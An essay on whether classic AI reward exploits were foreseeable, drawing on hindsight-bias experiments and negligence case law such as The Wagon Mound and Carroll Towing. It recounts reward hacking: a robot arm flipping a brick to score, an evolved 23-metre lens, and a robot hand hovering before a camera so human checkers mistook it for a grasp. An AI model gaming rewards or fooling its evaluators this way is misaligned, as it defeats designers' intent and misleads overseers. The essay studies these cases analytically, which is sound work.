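# Were Classic AI Reward Exploits Foreseeable? Hindsight Bias and the Designer's Fault

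## What it means to blame the designer for a reward exploit

A reward exploit is behaviour that scores highly on the measure a designer wrote for a learning or evolving computer system, without achieving what the designer intended. Researchers have seen reward exploits since at least the 1990s, in simulated animals, game-playing programs and robot arms. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 examples by the time of *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind whose title is another name for the phenomenon. Many of the examples look like plain design mistakes once explained, and people often say the designer should have seen them coming. Whether that is fair depends on what the accusation means, and on how much of the accuser's confidence comes from knowing the outcome.

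A case from optics shows the difficulty. In 1990 the organisers of the International Lens Design Conference set participants a problem called the "monochromatic quartet", which was to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass to form the sharpest possible image in light of a single colour. The score was the average blur at three angles, with blur measured as the size of the smudge that light from a single distant point leaves on the image. The rules, reprinted in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002), required a focal length of 100 mm, distortion under 1%, and a thickness of at least 2 mm for each piece of glass. They also included the statement "there is no upper limit on the size of the lens".

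More than a decade later, a team at Université Laval in Quebec gave the puzzle to evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many candidate designs, keep the better ones, vary them at random and repeat. One resulting design met the formal specification and had 23% less blur than the best contest entry, but it was "23 meters long!" (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*). A single lens in it was over 20 metres thick, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field.

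(Lehman and colleagues also say that the evolved design won "by a factor of two". The Laval team's own figures are 0.00167 mm of blur against 0.00218 mm. The larger number may come from a different lens that the same team worked on. It is a reason to go back to the original papers wherever they exist.)

In simulated evolution, the measure is a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate and so determines which ones reproduce. The Laval team's 2002 function did not include length and depended only on the average blur in millimetres, $B$, and the largest distortion in per cent, $D$. The fitness was $1/(1+B)$ when $D$ was at most 1, and $1/(D(1+B))$ when $D$ was larger.

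Systems that learn by trial and error have a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. The system is trained to maximise that score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it, which put the bottom face on top.

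In either setting, the designer is whoever chose the measure and the training setup, even if someone else first wrote the measure. For the 23-metre lens, the designer is the Laval team, not the conference organisers.

### Cause, error and blame

"It was the designer's fault" can be a claim about causation, error or blame, and people easily switch from one meaning to another.

The causal claim, that the designer's choice produced the behaviour, is nearly always true. Krakovna and colleagues trace such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training just described). Nor can the machine be blamed instead. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, repeat the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which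 plays a causal part but intends nothing. Any blame would therefore have to fall on people. But the same kind of choice also produces systems that work, so showing that a designer's choice caused the behaviour is not enough to justify criticising the designer.

Saying that the designer made an error adds the claim that the measure failed to capture what the designer wanted. This is clear for the Lego brick but hard to establish for the lens. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which sets out one solution to the lens puzzle, does not claim that the solution is practical and adds that "the problem did not require it to be so". The puzzle served as a test of optimisation methods, and by that standard a 23-metre lens is a legitimate win. Gagné and colleagues entered it for an award on that basis, pointing out that experts had thought the best designs of 1990 were unbeatable. Lehman and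 colleagues, whose co-authors include the Laval team, nevertheless classify the lens under misspecified fitness functions because it "was not realistic". Whether the lens counts as a reward exploit therefore depends on whether the designer wanted a better benchmark score or a lens that a workshop could grind.

Blame also requires that a competent person would have avoided the result. Cooper and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that blame combines causation with faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection, freedom to act otherwise, and knowledge of the possible consequences. Foreseeability concerns the knowledge condition. An exploit is foreseeable if a competent person in the designer's position, with the knowledge then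 available, would have seen it as a real possibility. If nobody could have foreseen an exploit, the designer may still have caused it and made an error, but is not to blame for it.

A foreseeable exploit is not always the designer's fault, though. A designer might foresee that a search could return an absurdly long lens and reasonably let it run anyway, because a bad design can be discarded without harm.

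Feinberg's account concerns harm, and most of the classic exploits harmed nobody. The 23-metre lens, for example, existed only as numbers in a design program. Fault in such cases has to mean falling short of competent practice. This is close to what engineers call a standard of care, which Cooper and colleagues describe as the behaviour and output that people expect of sound work. It does not mean legal liability, but the courts' tests are useful because courts have thought hard about what a careful person should foresee.

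### How the description changes the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Psychologists have measured it in experiments. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about it before telling any stories, and ask for some leeway for researchers who report that a result surprised them.

The lens example illustrates hindsight bias. A reader who has heard about the 23-metre lens easily notices the words "no upper limit" in the rules, but in 1990 they were one condition among a dozen. The contestants had read them too, and had every incentive to use them. Yet the best contest entry was about 34 centimetres long, based on adding up the thicknesses and gaps that Beaulieu and colleagues list. The 11 best entries fell into two families of similar designs, and the organisers concluded that these appeared to be the best possible. This suggests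 that the giant lens wasn't obvious, but the evidence is not decisive because lens designers mostly relied on software that improves a starting design in small steps. A conventional starting point therefore tended to give a conventional size, whatever the contestants might have imagined.

Blame also depends heavily on what exactly the designer is supposed to have foreseen. Someone who knows optimisation would have expected a search to push a quantity to an extreme when the measure doesn't penalise it, so a designer who missed that general risk looks careless. But it is hard to believe that anyone would have predicted that one of four lenses would grow to more than 20 metres and the blur would fall by 23%, so the same designer looks blameless for not foreseeing that particular result.

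A designer can reasonably be expected to foresee a failure only in enough detail to act on it. "The lens may come out too large to build" is specific enough to prompt a limit on size, and the designer could set that limit without knowing the figure of 23 metres. A vaguer prediction such as "something will go wrong" is true of almost any system and suggests no precaution, while if foresight had to include every detail, no designer could be blamed.

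At that level the lens was foreseeable. In their 2002 runs, Beaulieu and colleagues limited each piece of glass to between 2 and 250 mm thick, and remarked that their bounds were wide enough to cover all physically feasible solutions. A search with that bound could not have produced a lens over 20 metres thick, so the later runs must have relaxed or dropped it. The team also considered length when they worked on a lens for a real imaging application. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) gives the specification, which required the whole assembly to be shorter than 44 mm.

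### Three views of the designer's position

One view is that designers could have found the flaw by reading the reward function, which is short enough for them to inspect every term. A reward for the height of a brick's bottom face also rewards turning the brick over, and a designer can see this without an experiment by asking what else would raise the reward. Similarly, a fitness function that omits length places no limit on it. On this view, a surprising result shows only that nobody asked that question.

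The opposing view is that the flaw becomes visible only after the system has found it. Even a short measure ranks an enormous set of behaviours, and Lehman and colleagues recall a well-known result of computer science that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. Even the Lego task needs more conditions than one would guess. The red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Krakovna and colleagues note how easy it is to miss one of these conditions, and add that the faulty assumptions are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Expertise may even make this worse, since Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts don't think to rule out some solutions in a fitness function because they find them too ridiculous. A later critic has only one loophole to examine and knows where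 it is, while the designer had to search for all of them without knowing whether there were any.

One can also accept most of both positions. A designer can be confident that some exploit will turn up without being able to say which, so competence depends less on writing a perfect measure than on checking the result before trusting it. A designer who is at fault is at fault for failing to check. By this standard the Laval team did nothing wrong with the lens, since they noticed the length and put it on a slide. But checking can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the people checking it mistook this for a grasp.

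Probably none of these views is right about every exploit. The charge that the designers didn't read their own formula fits the Lego reward rather well, but it doesn't fit the robot hand, because nobody wrote a formula that mentioned the camera.

### Five questions to put to a case

Which view fits a given exploit depends on facts that the usual short retelling leaves out:

- What did people in the field know at the time?
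- What did the designer expect to happen?
- What would it have cost to find the exploit in advance?
- What did it cost to fix?
- Did the fix hold?

Whether a designer is to blame depends partly on the date, because the standard of competence changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", or self-copying code, when worms were still new. It spread much faster than the programmer had expected. That would be no excuse today, but the researcher Batya Friedman asked whether it was negligent then, given how little experience anyone had. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that, although programmers have long called bugs inevitable, new tools and changing norms can make such a bug sloppy. A reward exploit that was excusable in 1994 may not be excusable in 2026, after three decades of published examples.

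The designer's own expectations are weaker evidence. Sincere surprise shows that this designer did not foresee the exploit, but it doesn't show whether a competent designer would have. A record made beforehand is better evidence than a recollection. The 250 mm bound of 2002 is valuable because it shows what the team thought about size before any giant lens existed.

The cost of finding an exploit and the cost of fixing it are easy to confuse. A repair that takes one line makes the mistake look elementary, but the line is short because somebody already knows what to put in it. In the case of the lens both costs were low. The fix was a single number. As for finding the problem, the 2002 runs took two to three hours of computing each, and one trial run without the bound, followed by a glance at the dimensions, might well have been enough. The limit did not even cost much sharpness. After a further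 round of evolution the best design of 2002 had a blur of 0.0016 mm and a length of about 59 centimetres, which puts it level with the 23-metre lens. (The comparison is rough, because the 2002 paper and the 2007 slides give slightly different figures for the best contest entry.)

The specification for the real imaging lens did limit length. The evolved design met that limit and had about half the blur of the design that human experts produced in some 40 hours. But when Thibault and colleagues simulated small manufacturing errors, the worst single error raised the blur of the human design by 109% and that of the evolved design by 1,500%. Nine in ten copies of the human design would keep their blur under 32 micrometres, compared with 63 for the evolved design. The limit on length had worked, but the search produced a fragile lens because its measure didn't include manufacturing. Thibault and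 colleagues say that a criterion for manufacturing would have been easy to add. They also say that human designers discard bad designs from experience as they go, and that what makes a lens shape good is "somewhat difficult to put into numbers".

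## What experiments show about judging decisions after the outcome is known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage included facts that favored each side. The Gurkhas were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids, for instance, but they numbered only about 12,000. The students then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

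One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence saying how the war had ended, but each was given a different ending, so most of them read a false one. Among English-speaking students, those told no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate was 21% among those told no ending and 38% among those told it had happened. Each student's probabilities for the four possible endings had to add up to 100%, but the four groups' average estimates for the endings they had been told add up to 171%, so the groups can't all have been seeing the situation more clearly. Across this and three other events, people rated an outcome more likely when told it had happened in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

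Knowing the ending also changed which details seemed to matter. One sentence mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who knew no ending rated this detail 4.3, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8. The words "no upper limit" in the lens contest rules probably stand out to a modern reader for the same reason.

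Asking people to set the outcome aside made little difference. Fischhoff told a new group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another group guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This task most resembles judging a designer, because the critic has to work out what someone else could have seen. Fischhoff compares it to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where a person starting at the entrance would get lost.

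### From probabilities to verdicts

Even a shift of ten points can reverse a verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a case about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and flood the land upstream unless the city paid an operator to watch the river and raise the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

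Some participants followed a planning meeting held before any flood, while others followed a trial held after one, with almost exactly the same testimony. In the first group, 24% thought the city should hire an operator, but 57.7% of the second group held the city responsible for not having hired one.

The evidence supported either answer. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge, and a retired dock inspector claimed that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. A reasonable person could put the risk at 5% or at 15%, and many participants chose one of those two numbers. Whether an exploit was "a real possibility" is a threshold question too, so a small change in a critic's estimate of the probability may reverse the verdict.

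Kamin and Rachlinski add that the people who judged beforehand may have been the ones who were wrong, since people might underestimate the likelihood of events that haven't happened yet. The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. A designer who sees no problem in a reward function may be making the same mistake.

### Professional judges

Training and experience give only partial protection against hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges on several common errors of judgement. To test for hindsight bias, they described a prisoner who had sued over poor medical treatment after a court had dismissed similar claims from the same prisoner. The trial court required the prisoner to get permission before suing again, and the prisoner appealed. Each judge learned one of three results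 of the appeal and then said which had been most likely.

| Result of the appeal | Judges who learned of this result and called it the most likely | Judges who learned of another result but called this one the most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 40.4% and 27.8% |
| Penalty cancelled | 51.9% | 21.1% and 11.1% |
| Case returned for a milder penalty | 38.6% | 7.4% and 20.4% |

The percentages in the middle column add up to 172%, whereas they would add up to about 100% if knowing the result had made no difference.

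The same three researchers later found that judges resisted the bias when deciding whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search a car. About 24% of judges thought the grounds were sufficient when the officer asked for a warrant in advance, compared with about 28% when they knew the search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon. This difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the detailed rules on police searches make judges reason step by step instead of relying on an impression. If that is right, it's a reason to answer a fixed set of questions about a reward exploit before judging how obvious it was, though a single null result is weak evidence for this.

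In an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), 84 German judges assessed a criminal case either with or without knowing its outcome, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Those who knew the outcome found that particular harm more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence as a result. But the two groups did not differ significantly on whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable. This suggests that critics can be more confident in saying that a designer should have expected some exploit than in saying that the designer should have expected the specific one that occurred. The evidence is weak, though, because the judges who knew the outcome may have had it in mind when answering the general question.

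### How large and how reliable the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it do. In an earlier survey of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size, which is close to the 2004 result.

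Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. In the 2004 analysis, effects were smaller for stories about real events, which resemble exploit anecdotes more closely. According to Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), the earlier analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the later one used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation.

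Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. About a hundred other studies support the bias, so it is hardly in doubt as an average tendency, but nobody can assume that a particular critic is showing it.

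### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. It's easy to confuse with hindsight bias, but a person can have one without the other. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated the two by telling participants the odds. In one case, a surgeon operates on a patient with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that the patient survived and others that the patient died. They all had the same information about the risk as the surgeon, so they didn't have to remember or estimate it. Participants rated the decision as worse when the patient died, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

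Telling a critic that an exploit was improbable would therefore not be enough to ensure a fair judgment. The critic might agree that the chance was one in twenty and still think less of a designer whose system found the exploit than of one who took the same risk but whose system didn't find it.

The flood experiment probably mixes the two biases. Participants who held the city responsible put the yearly risk at 17.8% on average, and those at the planning meeting who wanted an operator put it at 15.9%. Participants who decided against the precaution gave about 7% in both settings. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some people may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match.

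### Obvious inventions and later repairs

The closest tested parallel to calling an exploit obvious comes from patent law. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, at the time, to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but the people who judge this have usually just had the invention explained to them. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the legal scholar Gregory Mandel tested how knowing the invention affected the judgments of mock jurors. One invention was a baseball marked to show learners where to put their fingers for different pitches. Among participants who saw only the problem and what people in the field already knew, about a quarter thought a solution would have been obvious. Among those who also saw the marked ball, about three quarters thought so. Instructing participants to avoid hindsight did little to narrow the gap.

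The gap is wide partly because the two groups are doing different tasks. People who haven't seen the marked ball have to judge whether any solution would come to mind, while people who have seen it only judge whether that solution seems simple. Similarly, people who discuss reward exploits ask whether the designers should have realised that the arm could turn the brick over, which is an easier question than what could go wrong with a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face.

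Designers have a harder task than inventors in one respect. An inventor knows there is a problem and needs one solution, while a designer has to rule out every exploit and may not even know the measure has a flaw. But Mandel's participants were not skilled in the relevant field, and a specialist might have done better on either question.

Knowing about a repair can have a similar effect. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment in which Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave judges in Ohio a case about a petrol can. A man said the can had exploded because it lacked a mesh screen to stop flames, and the manufacturer denied that it had exploded. None of the judges who read only these facts held the manufacturer liable. Other judges also read that the manufacturer had later sent its customers a warning and recall letter, and that another judge had excluded the letter from the trial.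 A quarter of them held the manufacturer liable.

Some of this difference may not have been bias. A federal safety agency had ordered the letter, so the letter was some evidence that the can was dangerous. Similarly, the repair of a reward function proves that a repair was possible, but not that anyone had reason to look for one beforehand.

### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which asking people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers also failed.

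The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis, and judged how likely it had seemed. Physicians who first had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, though it did not disappear. Two or three alternatives are enough. Asking for ten backfires, because people find the later ones hard to think of and conclude that nothing else could have happened.

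People apparently need to come up with the reasons themselves. In a third version of the flood case, the judge told participants to consider how events might have gone differently, but didn't make them write anything down. With this instruction, 56.0% held the city responsible, compared with 57.7% without it.

It's hard to say how much improvement to expect in general. Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects on average. Both can be true because the average covers all kinds of attempts, including those that don't work.

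The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is to get the judgement before the outcome is known, or from someone who doesn't know it. In the flood experiment, the share in favour of the precaution was 34 percentage points lower at the planning meeting, where the outcome was unknown, than at the trial. Courts could try splitting a trial so that jurors assess the defendant's care before they hear about the damage, but Kamin and Rachlinski point out that jurors would hardly believe that nothing had happened. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time, but this would fail if the case was famous.

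Similarly, an engineer who has read about a classic reward exploit, such as the flipped Lego brick, can no longer judge its reward function without knowing the outcome. A fair test would need unfamiliar reward functions, including some that had caused no trouble.

### Exploit stories and the missing comparison

Participants in the experiments above judged wars, lawsuits, floods, operations and baseballs, not reward functions. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* names fields such as clinical diagnosis, patents and safety engineering, but not AI. Applying the findings to reward exploits is therefore an extrapolation, although researchers in simulated evolution already cite hindsight bias when they defend having been surprised.

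Hindsight bias is probably strong in judgments of reward exploits. Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with the quality of the story, and that a surprising outcome increases it only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Anecdotes about exploits nearly always include such an explanation. For example, the flipped Lego brick stops sounding bizarre once the reader learns what the reward measured.

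In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found that people misremembered their earlier estimates both after learning the true answers and after learning the answers to other questions in the same domain. A reader who knows dozens of exploits may likewise overestimate what a newcomer to the subject, or anyone in 1994, would have noticed.

Self-interest can make a failure seem either more or less foreseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control when something failed tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. That would make designers too quick to say they could not have foreseen an exploit, and critics too quick to dismiss that claim.

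Exploit stories also leave out the reward functions that were just as loosely specified but worked. Almost every reward function, whether exploited or successful, omits something the designer wanted, since nobody writes down everything they want. A critic needs to know how often such an omission leads to an exploit, and a collection of exploits can't show this, however long it is.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave their judges a problem with the same structure. A barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and a carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, compared with 1% for a carefully secured one. In 100,000 barrels there would be about 90 accidents from carelessness and 999 from bad luck, so the chance that carelessness caused this accident is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, and about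 as many said the chance was above 75%. The judges had been told how many barrels were secured carefully, but readers of exploit stories are never given the equivalent number.

The lens contest is unusual because it lets us partly compare different outcomes of the same design decision. Under a scoring rule with the same gap, people using conventional software produced lenses of ordinary size, while an evolutionary search produced a 23-metre lens. The gap alone therefore does not explain the difference.

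Exploits may still have been foreseeable. Because of hindsight bias, the feeling that a flaw was obvious is only weak evidence that it was, but some flaws feel obvious afterwards because they were obvious beforehand. If half of all competent engineers would have spotted a flaw, the bias might lead a critic to think that two thirds would have, but the critic would still be right that many could have seen it.

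An outcome can also be legitimate evidence of how likely it was, as the legal article *Hindsight Evidence* argues. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth war, that person can reasonably raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60%. Historians don't have five identical wars to compare, but a designer can repeat the same training process. If the exploit appears in nine runs out of ten, it was likely to happen. A single trial run would then probably have exposed it, though this doesn't show that a person could have predicted it by reading the reward function.

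## How negligence law decides what should have been foreseen

Courts regularly have to decide, after an accident, what a careful person would have expected before it. Critics of a reward exploit have to make the same kind of judgment about the designer, and judges have been giving written reasons for their decisions since the nineteenth century. In law, people are negligent if they cause harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Much of the difficulty is deciding what that person would have foreseen, and in how much detail.

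### The reasonable person

The classic definition of negligence comes from an English case of 1856, Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks. The company had installed a fireplug, a stopper in the water main for firefighters to use, near Mr Blyth's house, following the best system then known. During a severe frost the plug failed and water flooded the house. Baron Alderson, one of the judges, defined negligence as doing something that a prudent and reasonable person would not do, or failing to do something that a reasonable person would do. The company had not been negligent, because Birmingham had not seen such cold for a very long time and a reasonable company would not have planned for it. Baron Martin added that holding the company liable would make it an insurer, which has to pay however careful it has been.

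Negligence law judges a defendant against a reasonable person, who may have better judgement than the defendant. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells the case of Vaughan v Menlove (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he had not been intelligent enough to know better, but the court rejected this defence. The reasonable person also differs from the average person, who, as Rane points out, may sometimes text while driving. A designer's sincere surprise at an exploit would therefore not be a defence in itself, nor would the fact that most people would have been just as surprised.

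The standard is higher for people who claim a special skill. A court compares a surgeon with an ordinarily competent surgeon, and a ship's officer with someone of ordinary maritime skill and experience. The designer of a reward function would have to match a competent machine learning practitioner of the time, not the best researcher in the field. This standard is hard to apply to the earliest exploits, because so few people did such work in the 1990s that there was hardly an ordinary practitioner to use for comparison.

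### Weighing the precaution against the risk

A reasonable person does not take every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained which ones are worth taking. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted their ropes. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank with her cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

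Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities. $P$ is the probability that the barge will break away, $L$ is the gravity of the resulting injury if she does, and $B$ is the burden of adequate precautions. The owner has taken too little care if

$$B < P \times L$$

(Justia's copy of the opinion prints the inequality backwards, but Hand's words beside it are clear.) The drawbridge in the flood experiment fits this formula, with the operator's pay as $B$ and the cost of a flood as $L$.

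Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison", so the attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The Second Circuit decided only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away.

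The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but none from the collision, because an attendant could have called for the pumps but could not have kept the barges at the pier. Similarly, a designer who skips a trial run is at fault only for the exploits a trial run would have revealed.

For reward exploits, $P$ has to be the probability as it appeared beforehand, which hindsight bias leads people to overestimate. $L$ was tiny for most of the classic exploits, so a designer could reasonably skip precautions that would be essential for a system that drives a car. $B$ has to include the burden of finding the flaw as well as fixing it.

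One precaution may also prevent many different harms. Watching a trial run could expose any of a large number of exploits, so the burden of watching should be compared with the total expected loss from all of them, $P_1L_1 + P_2L_2 + \dots$, even if each is improbable. A designer can therefore be negligent for not watching what a system does, even if failing to predict any particular exploit would not be negligent.

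### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Until 1961, the leading English authority on unexpected consequences was Re Polemis, a 1921 case. Dockworkers let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. A falling board could be expected to do some damage but not to start a fire. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held the ship's charterers responsible for all the direct consequences of the dockworkers' carelessness.

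The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), better known as The Wagon Mound (No 1). The Wagon Mound was a ship that spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil spread to a wharf where people were welding. According to the study guide Quimbee, the wharf's supervisor asked whether the oil could catch fire, was told it could not, and told the welders to carry on. Some days later, according to Casebriefs, molten metal ignited cotton waste floating on the water, the oil caught fire, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

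The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil also clogged the wharf's slipways. The operators should have foreseen that different and smaller kind of damage, but the Privy Council ruled that this did not make them liable for the fire. Liability depends on whether the damage that happened is "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

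The wharf's owners supplied some of the best evidence that the fire was unforeseeable. At the trial they insisted that the ship must have spilled petrol, solely because they believed furnace oil would not have caught fire. Their disbelief is valuable evidence because they already knew about the fire, and hindsight bias would push people towards thinking that furnace oil could have caused it. In the history of reward exploits, the nearest equivalent would be a designer who sees the strange behaviour and first suspects a fault elsewhere in the program.

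One of the Australian judges had said that an ordinary person would unhesitatingly say the spilled oil caused the fire. Viscount Simonds, who delivered the Privy Council's judgment, replied that the same person would probably have added, "I never should have thought it possible." He also wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise." The spill was a cause of the fire, but that did not settle whether anyone was to blame for it.

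The House of Lords went the other way in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone to tea, leaving an open manhole with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten took a lamp into the tent to explore. The lamp fell down the hole, where some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion.

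The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 article in the Sydney Law Review, reports that the Post Office's lawyer admitted in the House of Lords that minor burns might have been foreseen but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. The Lords found for the boy. Burns were foreseeable once children could get at the lamps, and Lord Guest regarded the explosion as just one way paraffin can burn someone. Lord Jenkins imagined one boy who upset the lamp over himself and set his clothes alight, and another whose lamp exploded in his face. It did not seem right to him to compensate only the first. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand much precision, "since the facets of misadventure are innumerable".

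Nine months later, Lord Pearce also sat in the Court of Appeal in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), which the injured person lost. A factory heated metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. A worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned people nearby, including Doughty, who had come to give the foreman a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years. Experiments after the accident showed that asbestos cement gives off water when heated above 500°C. The water turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

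Doughty's lawyer relied on Hughes and argued that the eruption was only a more dramatic version of a foreseeable accident, since everyone knew that an object falling into the bath might splash and burn somebody. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Pearce called this description "quite unrealistic". A splash happens when an object hits the surface, whereas this eruption came from a chemical change beneath it.

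| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Which one the court used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wagon Mound | Damage from spilled oil | Fire in oil floating on water | Narrow, so not liable |
| Hughes | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Explosion of paraffin vapour | Broad, so liable |
| Doughty | Burns from hot liquid leaving the bath | Eruption after a chemical change in the cover | Narrow, so not liable |

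In all three cases the harm was foreseeable only if described broadly. The rule that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable doesn't specify which description a court should use. Merrills, a law lecturer writing in the Ottawa Law Review a little over ten years after The Wagon Mound, observed that later judgments seemed to have brought back some of the refinements that the case was supposed to have removed.

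Lord Reid's phrase "a known source of danger" is probably the best way to reconcile Hughes with Doughty. The lamp in Hughes was a known source of danger that behaved unpredictably, whereas nobody in Doughty knew that the cover was dangerous at all. The cases also differ in who was at risk. A splash would have reached only about a foot from the bath, and by the time Doughty came that close, if he ever did, the cover had already slid in without splashing. But these differences do not fully reconcile the cases, because the factory already had a reason to keep the cover out of the bath, and doing so would have prevented the eruption.

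Reward exploits raise the same problem of description. A designer could have predicted that the arm would find some way to raise the brick's bottom face without stacking it, but it would have been harder to predict that the arm would flip the brick over. Lord Reid's distinction suggests that foreseeing the general kind of exploit is enough, since the arm exploited the very quantity the designer chose to reward. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera is a less clear case. Everyone knows that a flat picture can hide distance, but a designer might not have thought of the camera as a source of danger. The closest match to the asbestos cover would be a system that exploits a simulator fault nobody knew about.

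### Common practice as a defence

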